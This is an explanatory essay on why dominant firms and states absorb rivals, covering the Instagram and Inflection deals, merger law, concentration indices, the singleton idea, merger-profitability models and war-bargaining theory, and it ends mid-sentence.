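# Why dominant organisations absorb their rivals, and what advanced AI could change

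## What does it mean for one organisation to absorb another?

On 9 April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched in 2010, for about $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram had 30 million users, 13 full-time employees and no income, according to Fortune's *Here's proof that Instagram was one of the smartest acquisitions ever* (2016). Primack (2012) reported in *Did Facebook panic?* that venture capitalists had valued Instagram at half the agreed price the week before. Facebook's shares then fell, which reduced the deal's value to $715 million by the time it closed. The team moved to Facebook and the app kept running under its own name, as Facebook (2012) had promised when it announced the purchase.

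Many large organisations have grown by absorbing others, often ones that might have challenged them. Firms buy competitors, and states annex their neighbours or federate with them. Economists study mergers and market concentration, while historians and political scientists study how empires, unions and blocs form. Capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) might remove some of the frictions that have so far kept firms and states from growing without limit.

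### Control that lasts

An organisation absorbs a rival when it gains lasting control of the rival's people, assets or decisions, by purchase, agreement or force, without destroying what makes them useful. Merger lawyers have already worked out much of what "lasting control" means, because regulators must know which deals they may examine. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004 (reprinted in European Commission, 2021), a deal counts when it brings a lasting change of control, and control is the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) explains that nobody has to prove that the new owner uses its influence, as long as it effectively could. By this test, Facebook controlled Instagram from the day the deal closed, however much freedom it gave the founders.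 In one case about hotel-management contracts, the Commission accepted a minimum term of ten to fifteen years as lasting but thought three years too short.

The test also applies to states, which can use force to absorb a rival where a business would use money. It also distinguishes absorption from three other things that can happen to a rival.

A firm can destroy a rival by buying it and shutting it down. Facebook's managers seem to have considered doing this to Instagram, judging by internal messages in the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), which the US competition agency filed in its lawsuit against the company (by then renamed Meta) over the purchase. In the messages, one stated purpose of the deal was to "neutralize a potential competitor". But Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to keep Instagram running, because closing it would leave a gap in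 the market for someone else to fill. He also planned to put future development into Facebook's own products, a step towards letting Instagram wither. The FTC, as the plaintiff, chose which messages to cite, but these suggest that absorbing a rival can protect a dominant firm better than destroying it.

A leader can also outgrow a rival by winning its customers while leaving the rival in control of its people, assets and decisions. TikTok, a short-video app, arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by early 2025, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the same lawsuit. TikTok took users' time from Facebook and Instagram without gaining control of any part of either. Meta responded by imitating it, and Americans now spend most of their time on Instagram watching short videos like TikTok's.

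An alliance is harder to distinguish from absorption, because an ally may have a great deal of influence. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025, in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger. Yet in an earlier decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA had counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's activities, on the ground that the 2019 investment gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI's policy. A rough test is whether the weaker party can still refuse what the stronger one wants. If it can, the two are allies, even if refusing would be expensive.

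### The forms it takes

| Form | What the absorber comes to control | What may stay outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | The assets, staff and decisions of both firms, under one management | Staff who choose to leave |
| Purchase | The rival's board, through voting shares, or particular assets | Staff who choose to leave, and any assets the seller keeps |
| Hiring away the team | People and their know-how, often with a licence to the technology | The company itself, with its name and its investors |
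| Annexation | Territory, taxes, law and armed force | The loyalty of the inhabitants |
| Federation | The powers that members hand to the centre, commonly defence and foreign policy | The powers that members keep |

The legal form is a poor guide to how much control has passed. Two firms can remain legally separate and still merge in practice if a contract puts them under permanent single management. The European Commission treated the accountancy firms Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand as merging in this way. German company law has a standard contract, the *Beherrschungsvertrag*, by which one company submits to the direction of another. In exceptional cases, dependence can give one firm control over another, for instance when a supplier gains decisive influence over a customer through very long-term contracts or credit combined with structural links between them.

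The definition is hardest to apply when a company hires away a rival's team, because nobody buys the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built a chatbot called Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Such deals are now called "reverse acquihires". On the European Commission's reading of the law, a non-exclusive licence cannot by itself amount to a business. The CMA found that Microsoft's arrangement did qualify as a merger, mainly because of the people involved. It reasoned that technology in this field goes out of date quickly without further work, so the developers and their knowledge are the core of the business, and that the former Inflection team could continue its old product plans inside Microsoft. The CMA then cleared the deal because it did little harm to competition, as Inflection had very few users and its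 rivals could easily copy its features.

Another reason to doubt that federation counts as absorption is that there may be no absorber. When roughly equal states set up a common authority, each loses some control and none gains control of the others. Company mergers raise the same difficulty. In some, one firm takes over another and keeps its own identity, while in others both dissolve into a new firm. A federation is a clear case of absorption only where one member dominates the common authority, as Prussia did in the German Empire of 1871.

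### Compatible rivals

Leaders are selective about which rivals they absorb. A compatible rival is one that the leader can absorb at low cost because its aims, methods and assets resemble or complement the leader's own. A rival can have similar aims, assets that fit the leader's, or a low cost of integration without having the other two.

Aims matter because acquired staff have to keep working, and they will do so more readily if the new owner has similar aims. Inflection's team had set out to create "personal AI for everyone", and could pursue that at Microsoft. Assets fit together when each side has something the other lacks. Facebook described the two apps as experiences that "complement each other" and offered Instagram its engineers and infrastructure. The FTC replied that Facebook had agreed to the deal without analysing any such gains, and that Google, Twitter or Apple could have supplied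 the same help. If so, Instagram was compatible with several buyers, and compatibility alone cannot explain why Facebook, rather than one of the others, bought it.

The cost of integration is the cost of bringing two organisations' staff, systems and habits under one management. Instagram had only 13 employees, so there was little to integrate, and Facebook reduced the cost further by leaving it largely to run itself. An absorber can nearly always save money this way, but it then gets less use out of what it bought.

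The similarity that makes a rival easy to absorb also tends to make it dangerous. Days before the deal to buy Instagram, Zuckerberg defended the high price by saying that Instagram was "pretty threatening" and could do Facebook real damage. An unrelated company would not have threatened Facebook, but it would not have been a good purchase either. A leader that wanted a close competitor's assets would be as likely to buy it as one that feared its competition, so we can't infer the motive from the purchase alone.

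The claim that leaders absorb compatible rivals is worth testing only if someone could have judged compatibility beforehand, from the rivals' products, staff and stated purposes. If rivals count as compatible because the leader absorbed them, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a market, a resource or a form of power that the few largest holders have between them. (EU lawyers use the same word for the merger itself.) The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

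HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each *s* is one firm's share in per cent. Squaring gives large firms more weight than small ones. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the leader buys the smallest firm, the shares become 50, 30 and 20, and the index rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

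When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index loses *a*² and *b*² and gains (*a* + *b*)², so it rises by 2*ab*. In the example, that is 2 × 40 × 10 = 800. Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points. They presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share above 30 per cent. The merging firms may rebut either presumption. The 1,800 and 100 thresholds date from 1982; regulators raised them in 2010 and restored them in 2023. Lawyers reviewing the third quarter of 2026 in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still work from the 2023 text.

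The index has two weaknesses as a measure of absorption. First, it does not distinguish absorption from other kinds of growth. If the smallest firm in the example had gone bankrupt and all its customers had moved to the leader, the index would still be 3,800. Second, it can rise when the leader has done nothing. If the firm with 20 per cent bought the firm with 10 per cent, the index would rise to 3,400, while the leader would stay at 40 per cent and face a stronger rival.

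Everything else depends on where the boundary of the market is drawn. If the market in the example is defined twice as broadly, it takes in ten more firms with 5 per cent each. The original four then hold 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, the index is 1,000, and the leader's purchase of the smallest firm adds only 200. Regulators would have presumed the deal unlawful in the narrower market, but in the wider one it falls well below the threshold, even though the firms themselves have not changed.

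The case against Meta depended on which apps counted as its rivals. The FTC wanted to count only apps for keeping up with friends, which left Facebook and Instagram competing with Snapchat and a minor network, MeWe. The US District Court for the District of Columbia also counted TikTok and YouTube, and on that basis found in November 2025 that Meta held no monopoly. Part of the evidence, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Key Excerpts*, was that users who lost access to Facebook and Instagram during outages turned first to TikTok and YouTube. The judge considered only whether Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and left open whether it had held one earlier. An appeals court will hear arguments in the case in January 2027, according to Perlman (2026) in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

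Besides shares of sales, the formula works equally well for shares of military spending or of the computing power that AI developers use, and the boundary problem applies to those too.

### The singleton

Even a score of 10,000 describes only one market, and a firm that has a market to itself is still subject to a government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the limiting case, in which there is no higher authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

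The idea of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler, which could arise if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another and penalised everyone else. A singleton can be diverse inside, as a liberal state is. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says only that humanity has to behave roughly like one coherent agent. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

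The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not, partly because human societies have joined into larger units over the long run. The hypothesis sets no date, so the existence of some two hundred states today is not evidence against it. It also does not specify how a singleton would form. One could arise from shared values, which would involve no absorption, or from a technological lead, which might depend more on suppressing rivals than on absorbing them.

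### Three claims that need separate evidence

An argument that moves from the Instagram deal to a singleton, and from there to disaster, makes three different claims that are easy to conflate: that leading organisations tend to absorb some of their rivals, that this process ends with a single organisation, and that such an end would be a catastrophe.

To find out whether leaders tend to absorb rivals, one has to count how many rivals they absorbed, how many stayed independent, and how often a leader tried and failed. The purchase of Instagram is only one case, and a list of famous purchases is not much better evidence, because it leaves out the companies that nobody bought.

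Dominant organisations can have a real tendency to absorb their rivals even if absorption stops before only one organisation is left. It may stop because each addition is harder to manage than the last, or because new rivals appear faster than the leader can buy them. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, then faced a new rival in TikTok. Anyone who expects a single survivor has to explain why no such obstacle would stop absorption at any stage, and more examples of mergers don't explain that.

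Whether a single survivor would be a catastrophe depends on what it did with its power and on who could correct it. Bostrom holds that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and sets out advantages as well as dangers. The outcome to fear is a catastrophic concentration of power, in which a small group becomes so powerful and unaccountable that others cannot check or remove it, possibly ever. A world republic whose citizens could vote out its leaders would be a singleton but not a catastrophic concentration of power. A junta that nobody could remove from power in one large country might come close to being one, even if many other states remained.

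## When does it pay to buy a rival?

Whether leading firms tend to absorb their rivals depends partly on whether it is profitable, and in economic theory it often isn't. Buying a lone newcomer usually pays, but buying one competitor out of many can leave the buyer poorer. The owners of the last independent firms may also ask for more than a monopoly is worth.

Economists have answered much of this question with a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as fixed, and the price settles at the level where buyers take everything. In a simple version, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that makes *q* while the others together make *X* then earns *q*(1 − *X* − *q*), which is highest when *q* is half of 1 − *X*. If all *n* firms choose this way, each makes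 1/(*n* + 1), the price is also 1/(*n* + 1), and each firm earns 1/(*n* + 1)².

| Number of firms | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.139 |

Total profit falls as the number of firms rises, because each firm ignores the profit its rivals lose when its extra output lowers the price.

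### Outbidding a newcomer

Suppose a monopolist earns 0.25 and a patent on a substitute product comes up for sale. A newcomer with the patent could enter the market and earn 0.111. If the monopolist buys it, the newcomer stays out and the monopolist avoids a fall in earnings from 0.25 to 0.111. The patent is worth 0.139 to the monopolist and only 0.111 to the newcomer, so the monopolist outbids the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982, in a version where the firms compete through research spending instead of bids. It holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn combined.

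The same calculation applies when the newcomer itself is for sale, since any price between 0.111 and 0.139 leaves both sides better off. A leader can therefore reasonably pay more for a start-up than an investor who wants only the start-up's own profits. This may explain why the price of Instagram was double the valuation venture capitalists had given it a week earlier.

An incumbent may even pay for technology it does not plan to use. *Entry*, a textbook chapter on game theory (Rasmusen, 2003), models a race in which the firm that does more research is more likely to win the patent. If the new product would earn less than the old one after launch costs, the incumbent spends more than the entrant and then leaves the patent unused. Rasmusen's example is the Romanoff Caviar Company, which announced in 1976 that it had developed synthetic caviar as a "defensive marketing weapon" and would sell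 it in the United States only if the Soviet Union launched its own first.

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends most on research is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped this assumption and reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so gets the patent less than half the time. When discovery depends on luck, more research tends to make it happen sooner, and an incumbent that makes the discovery sooner also loses the profits on its old product sooner. The effect is clearest for a drastic innovation, one so much better that the old product can no longer compete. If such an innovation would earn its owner 0.36, a newcomer gains the whole 0.36 by discovering it, but an incumbent already earning 0.25 gains only 0.11. In an auction for the patent, the incumbent would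 also bid up to 0.36, because somebody is about to get the patent and the old profits are lost whoever wins.

Chance alone does not reverse the result, though. It also decides the winner in Rasmusen's patent race. The incumbent there never spends less than the entrant, because research affects who gets the patent but not when. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* reverses the conclusion again. If anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget in advance, the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider. Others will make the discovery soon anyway, so the incumbent cannot protect its old profits by going slowly.

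The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about research. As *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, in models like Gilbert and Newbery's the slightest lead is enough to shut a rival out. In several others, including Reinganum's early ones, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of discovery, so no firm can get ahead. Most real research presumably falls between these extremes, and neither result seems to apply to leaders in general.

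Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that the incumbent outspends a more capable rival only if nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and then one firm buys the other out, because a monopoly is worth more than a duopoly. The market still ends up with a single owner, but the model doesn't show that leaders absorb newcomers, because the newcomer could just as well buy the incumbent's patent.

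### Mergers that lose money

Now suppose there are three firms, each earning 0.0625, and two of them merge. Together the two earned 0.125 before the merger. Afterwards the market has two firms earning 0.111 each, so the merged firm earns less than its two parts did, while the firm that stayed out earns 78 per cent more. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) first drew attention to this consequence of Cournot's model, now known as the merger paradox.

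The loss comes from the third firm's response. Before the merger, the other two firms produced 0.5 between them. Their single owner wants to produce less, because extra output from either plant now lowers the price it gets for the other's output. If the third firm kept its output at 0.25, the merged firm would cut back to 0.375 and earn 0.141, which is more than the two firms earned before. But the third firm responds to the higher price by expanding to 0.333. The merged firm also ends up producing 0.333, and its profit drops to 0.111. It would have earned more by continuing to produce 0.5, but it can't convince anyone that it will, because if the third firm stayed at 0.25, the merged firm would gain by cutting back.

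In general, a merger of *k* firms out of *n* pays only if

1/(*n* − *k* + 2)² > *k*/(*n* + 1)²

With five firms, four must merge to break even. Together they earn 4/36, or about 0.111, both before and after the merger. Salant and colleagues showed that this share, four of the five or 80 per cent, is the lowest break-even share for an industry of any size. With twelve firms, at least ten must merge to gain, and the loss is largest when seven merge. Two firms that merge always lose unless they are the only two in the market.

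On these assumptions, a leader that bought its rivals one by one would lose on every purchase except the last. This result is hard to believe, and it comes from the model's odd assumption that every firm can make any amount at the same unit cost. A firm with two plants therefore has no advantage over a firm with one, and after a merger the combined company is no bigger than each of its competitors.

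Real mergers usually bring together things that are costly to reproduce. In *Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger*, Perry and Porter (1985) rebuilt the model to include productive capital, which lowers a firm's costs the more of it the firm owns. In the three-firm market, the merging pair lose 0.014 if their costs stay the same. If the merger lets them close a plant, they need to save more than 0.014 in fixed costs, or about 22 per cent of what each firm earned before fixed costs. If it lowers the cost of each unit instead, they need to save only about 3 per cent of the gap between the unit cost and the highest price that any buyer would pay.

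Suppose instead that each extra unit from a plant costs more than the last, and that as output grows, this cost rises twice as fast as the price falls. Two plants can then make the same output more cheaply than one, and the outsider finds it harder to expand. The merger is now barely profitable, raising the merging pair's combined profit from 0.1111 to 0.1116. The outsider's profit rises by 19 per cent, though it spends nothing on the merger.

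Whether a merger is profitable also depends on how firms compete. When they sell differing products and set prices rather than quantities, outsiders respond to a merger by raising their own prices. Every merger is then profitable, though the outsiders gain more than the merging firms. Salant and colleagues left open how to interpret their result. Firms may not behave as Cournot supposed, some mergers may really lose money, or executives may foresee the losses and avoid such deals.

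### Why the last owners hold out

Because a firm that stays out of a merger can profit from it, its owner has a reason to refuse to sell. In a market of five firms, an independent earns 0.028. If the other four merge into a single competitor, the independent earns 0.111, four times as much, so an owner who expects this will not sell for 0.028.

Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, modelled an industry whose owners can buy one another's firms, and found that an owner can buy its way to monopoly only if the industry starts with few firms. The numbers above show why. With two firms, the buyer pays the other owner 0.111 and keeps 0.139 of the monopoly profit, more than the 0.111 it was earning. With three, a seller that alone refused would earn 0.111 in the resulting duopoly, so each of the two sellers wants that much. The buyer would pay 0.222 and keep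 0.028, less than half of the 0.0625 it earned before. With four, the three sellers together want 0.333, which is more than the entire monopoly profit.

Kamien and Zang's result conflicts with the economist John McGee's 1958 claim that, without legal restraints, anyone could monopolise an industry by merger and pay the former owners out of the monopoly profits. In *Mergers for Monopoly*, Mackay (1984) kept McGee's assumptions of no competition law and no new entrants, and still found the scheme likely to fail. The merged firms have to hold back output to keep the price up. Firms outside the merger can sell as much as they like at that price, so each of them earns more than a merged firm. A promoter who starts with nothing must offer every seller at least what it could earn outside, and the merged firms never earn enough to cover that.

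The promoter might make the deal conditional on every owner accepting. Then no owner can refuse to sell and still benefit from the high price. But the last owner to sign can block the deal, and can therefore demand more money for signing.

In theory, a buyer that already owns a good part of the industry is better placed than other buyers. It overpays for each new firm, but each purchase raises the price of the product, which makes the firms it already owned more valuable. In Mackay's model, such a buyer always finds some further purchases worthwhile, ignoring the cost of arranging them. It still gains less per firm than the owners it buys out.

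A leader buying up its rivals also faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Once the leader has completed a round of purchases, it can profit by starting another at a higher price. Owners who expect this wait for the later round, so the first one fails. Mackay suggested promising early sellers the difference if later sellers get more. Some gas pipelines had made producers a similar promise. Competition law might, perversely, have the same effect. If regulators will challenge any merger above a certain market share, owners can be confident that the buying will stop there, and they have no reason to wait.

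All this supposes that the firms outside can carry on unmolested. A leader that could credibly threaten to ruin them would pay much less.

### Entering in order to sell

A leader known to buy its rivals also gives people a reason to start new ones. Rasmusen shows this with an incumbent in a market where the price is 100 minus total output. Each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, each unit of output costs another 10, and staying in business costs 601. With no rival, the incumbent would build 40 units of capacity and make a profit of 999. An entrant would do best to build 30 units of capacity for 300, and would then earn 299 after its other costs. Without the prospect of a buyout, it would stay out because it would lose 1.

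The prospect of a buyout can make entry profitable for a firm that would lose money by competing. As competitors, the incumbent and the entrant would each earn 299 before the cost of capacity, so the entrant would not recover the 300 it spent on its plant. Under one owner, the same plants would earn 1,424, which is 826 more than the two firms' combined earnings as competitors. If the two sides split that surplus equally, the entrant gets its 299 plus 413, or 712 in all, for a profit of 412. The incumbent would like to deter entry by announcing that it will not buy anyone, but nobody would believe it, because once the entrant has built its plant, buying it is more profitable than competing with it.

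In this example the incumbent ends up with a profit of 412 instead of 999, so it would be far better off if the law barred it from buying rivals. Customers gain, because the two firms have together built 60 units of capacity and the survivor makes 45 units rather than 40. With other numbers, the wasted capacity could outweigh that gain.

Rasmusen argues that a queue of such entrants would protect the incumbent rather than drain it. Buying out one entrant achieves little when others are waiting to follow, so the incumbent would offer the first only a low price, and nobody would want to go first. The same point weakens the pre-emption argument, in which keeping a newcomer out was worth 0.139 only because no second newcomer was waiting to enter.

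### Which firms buy which

The models so far assume identical firms, so they cannot explain why a leader would want one rival rather than another. Two theories offer an explanation, both starting from how the stock market values the buyer and the target. This valuation is measured by Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. In practice, researchers usually use the market-to-book ratio, which divides market value by the value in the firm's accounts.

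*The Q-Theory of Mergers* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2002) treats a takeover as a purchase of used equipment. A firm of efficiency *z* with capital *K* produces *zK*, and a buyer runs whatever it acquires at its own efficiency. Buying a target with capital *K*₂ therefore adds (*z*₁ − *z*₂)*K*₂ to the two firms' combined output, where *z*₁ is the buyer's efficiency and *z*₂ the target's. The gain is largest when a very efficient firm buys a very inefficient one. Efficient firms have a high Q because the market values them highly relative to their capital, so firms with a high Q should buy firms with a low Q.

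Jovanovic and Rousseau tested this on American listed companies from 1971 to 2000. Spending on acquisitions rose with Q about 2.6 times as strongly as spending on new plant and equipment did. But their equation for acquisitions accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in what firms spent on them, so the theory leaves a great deal unexplained. They also cite an earlier finding that the buyer had the higher Q in more than two-thirds of mergers since 1973. Merger waves around 1900 and in the 1920s, 1980s and 1990s each followed a widening of the gap between high-Q and low-Q firms, though the wave of the 1960s did not. Their later paper, *Mergers as Reallocation* (2004), links such waves to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and later of information technology, as assets moved to the firms that could make better use of them.

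Rhodes-Kropf and Robinson (2004), in *The Market for Mergers and the Boundaries of the Firm*, studied 3,421 American mergers between 1978 and 2001. They too found that the buyer usually had the higher market-to-book ratio, in 62 per cent of cases, but the average gap was only about 15 per cent of the standard deviation within an industry. They then sorted the mergers by whether each firm's ratio was above or below its industry's median. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the shares expected if the same buyers and targets had been paired at random.

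| Buyer and target | Actual share | Share at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both above the median | 33% | 26% |
| Both below the median | 29% | 23% |
| Buyer above, target below | 26% | 32% |
| Buyer below, target above | 12% | 19% |

High-valued firms bought low-valued ones less often than would be expected by chance. Firms had a clear but not overwhelming tendency to buy others with similar valuations, which happened in 62 per cent of mergers, compared with the 49 per cent expected if firms were paired at random.

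Rhodes-Kropf and Robinson use complementarity to explain why strong firms merge with other strong firms. The best drug company can do more with the best new drug than the second-best company can. The second-best could still buy it, but would have to give up a larger part of the gain to the seller. As long as a good match adds enough value, strong buyers and strong sellers do better to keep looking for each other than to settle for the first partner they meet.

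In Rhodes-Kropf and Robinson's theory, finding a partner takes time, so when investors discount the future heavily and valuations are low, firms should become less choosy and the valuation gaps between merging firms should widen. Jovanovic and Rousseau's theory predicts the opposite, because the spread of Q is greater when valuations are high, and good firms then have more bad ones to improve. In the data, the typical gap between buyer and target was about ten times as large in periods of low valuation as in periods of high valuation, which favours Rhodes-Kropf and Robinson. They do not reject Jovanovic and Rousseau's theory, but think good management is one scarce asset among several. This would explain why buyers are on average valued slightly higher than their targets.

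It also suggests an answer to Salant's question of why the incumbent should be the buyer. Rhodes-Kropf and Robinson expect the buyer to be the firm whose managers can run the combined business better. The other firm could in principle be the buyer and promise those managers control, but the law enforces contracts only between separate parties, so nothing would oblige the new owner to keep that promise once the two firms are one company. A leader would then tend to be the buyer if it is good at running large businesses, but not if it was merely first in the market.

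Market-to-book ratios measure only indirectly how compatible a buyer and its target are. Two firms can rank equally high in their industries even if their staff, products and aims don't fit together. The sample also includes only deals between publicly traded companies, so it would exclude a purchase like that of Instagram, a private start-up with no income.

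## When does a weaker rival join rather than resist?

A company can usually stay in business after turning down a takeover offer, because the law protects it from attack by the bidder. States have much less protection. A powerful neighbour may invade a state that refuses to join it, so the terms a state will accept depend on how well it would do in a war.

### What an ally adds

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers affect a battle in which every fighter can aim at any enemy. Suppose forces of size *A* and *B* fight equally well. In a short moment *A* loses *kB* fighters and *B* loses *kA*, where *k* measures how deadly each fighter is. *A*² and *B*² then both fall by 2*kAB*, so the difference between them stays constant, which is Lanchester's square law. A force of 100 that destroys a force of 60 loses only 20 fighters, since √(100² −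 60²) = 80 survive.

Suppose a leader with a force of 100 faces three rivals with 60 each. If it fights them one at a time, it has 80 left after the first battle and about 53 after the second, and loses the third. If it first persuades one rival to join, it starts with 160 and has about 136 left after beating the other two.

Lanchester had a different rule for hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, where only a few on each side can fight at once. Both sides then lose equal numbers, so the difference *A* − *B* stays the same.

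| Battle | Square law | Narrow front |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (100) against three rivals, one at a time | Rivals win, 28 left | Rivals win, 80 left |
| Leader (100) against three rivals together | Rivals win, 150 left | Rivals win, 80 left |
| Leader and one ally (160) against two rivals, one at a time | Leader wins, 136 left | Leader wins, 40 left |
| Leader and one ally (160) against two rivals together | Leader wins, 106 left | Leader wins, 40 left |

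The rivals gain nothing by fighting together on a narrow front, though the leader still needs an ally to win. The square law also fails when one side fights from strong defences, when troops flee long before they are all dead, or when a rival can rebuild its army between battles. It is of little use for understanding states with nuclear weapons, because even a small arsenal can do terrible damage to a much larger enemy.

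Where the law does hold, a leader can be stronger than any one rival but far weaker than all of them combined. This leader would need a force of about 104 to beat the three rivals one at a time, but more than 180 to beat them together. The first rival to join the leader decides the war, because the remaining two then lose even if they unite.

That rival can demand a lot beforehand, but its position afterwards is poor. If both armies lose the same proportion of their troops, 85 of the 136 survivors belong to the leader and 51 to the ally. The ally is still as weak relative to the leader as it was at the start, and it has helped destroy the only states that might have come to its aid.

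### Why not settle without a fight?

War is expensive even for the winner, so the two sides should be able to find terms that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning it, and war costs each side 1. The stronger side can expect 9 − 1 = 8 from a war and the weaker side 1 − 1 = 0, so any split that gives the stronger side between 8 and 10 is better for both than war. In general, if the prize is worth 1, the stronger side's chance of winning is *p*, and war costs the stronger side *c*₁ and the weaker side *c*₂, both sides do better than war when the stronger side's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

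Such a range always exists if neither government likes gambling for its own sake and the two sides can divide the prize. Even independence can be divided, as when a federation leaves some powers with its members. One side can also pay the other for what it takes, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

The two sides may still fail to reach a deal within the range because they disagree about how likely each is to win. If the weaker side in the example puts its own chance at 0.4, it expects 4 − 1 = 3 from a war and will not accept less. The stronger side wants at least 8, so together they want more than there is to divide. Comparing what they know may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and an army that revealed its plan for winning might no longer be able to win. Fearon adds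 that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue, as Finland and the Chechens did against much larger opponents.

### Promises the stronger side can break

Even two sides that agree about the odds may be unable to settle, because the stronger side can't commit itself to keeping a deal. This is called the commitment problem. Suppose the stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and the two sides agree to roll a ten-sided die instead. The stronger side takes everything on a roll of one to nine and leaves the other alone on a ten. The odds are the same as in a war, and both sides avoid the losses from fighting. But if a ten comes up, the stronger side can invade anyway, which raises the weaker side's chance of losing everything from 0.9 to 0.99. The weaker side could instead give up at once in return for compensation, but the stronger side could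 take the compensation back once it was in control.

At these odds, war is worth nothing to the weaker side, so it may as well surrender, even in return for a promise it doesn't believe. A rival with better prospects has more to lose. If the leader's chance of winning is only 0.7, war is worth 6 to the leader and 2 to the rival, and both would prefer a deal that gave the rival 3. But if the rival has to disband its army first, the leader can take everything, so a rival that expects this will fight. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to prevent the absorption of a fairly strong rival than of a hopeless one.

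Fearon analyses the same difficulty in wars that a declining state starts against a rising one. Suppose the two divide something worth 1 every year, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase permanently from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The declining state values next year's gains at a fraction *δ* of this year's, and a war would cost it *c*. Even if the rising state offers everything this year, the declining state does better to attack now if

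*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

With *δ* at 0.9, an increase from 0.6 to 0.65 does not lead to war, because the rising state can make up for it with concessions this year. An increase to 0.7 does lead to war, unless fighting would do the declining state damage equal to at least three years of the whole prize. The declining state attacks because it expects to accept much worse peacetime terms once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later invasion.

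Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts of power as the common element in several kinds of commitment problem, including disputes over things that themselves bring power, such as the Golan Heights. Absorption usually involves such a shift, since the rival hands over its means to resist. Even a small concession can have the same effect. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it expected him to use them to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to may have contributed to the war that followed, though each side's uncertainty about the other also played a part.

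### What makes a promise credible

An outside power can guarantee a deal by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. The guarantee lasts only as long as the guarantor is strong enough to carry out the threat, so it is weakest against a leader that has already absorbed most of its other rivals.

The two sides can also set up shared institutions, with courts that bind both and a veto for the weaker member. A veto protects its holder only if a leader that ignored it would face consequences. Other members may come to the holder's defence because they could be next, which makes joining a union of several members safer than joining a single powerful state. AI systems might also be able to bind themselves in ways that governments can't.

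A rival may insist on keeping its own army, or the stronger side may limit its own gains. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too, which Fearon interprets as a way of removing their reason to attack. All such safeguards have a drawback for the absorber, because it does not control whatever the rival keeps for its own protection.

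Similar aims reduce the need for safeguards, because the rival loses less if the stronger side breaks its word. Suppose the rival values what the leader would do with the prize at a fraction *s* of what it could do with the prize itself. At odds of 0.7, the rival expects 3 + 7*s* − 1 from fighting and 10*s* from giving up everything. It does better to give up everything if *s* is more than two-thirds. More generally, it will join without any promise if

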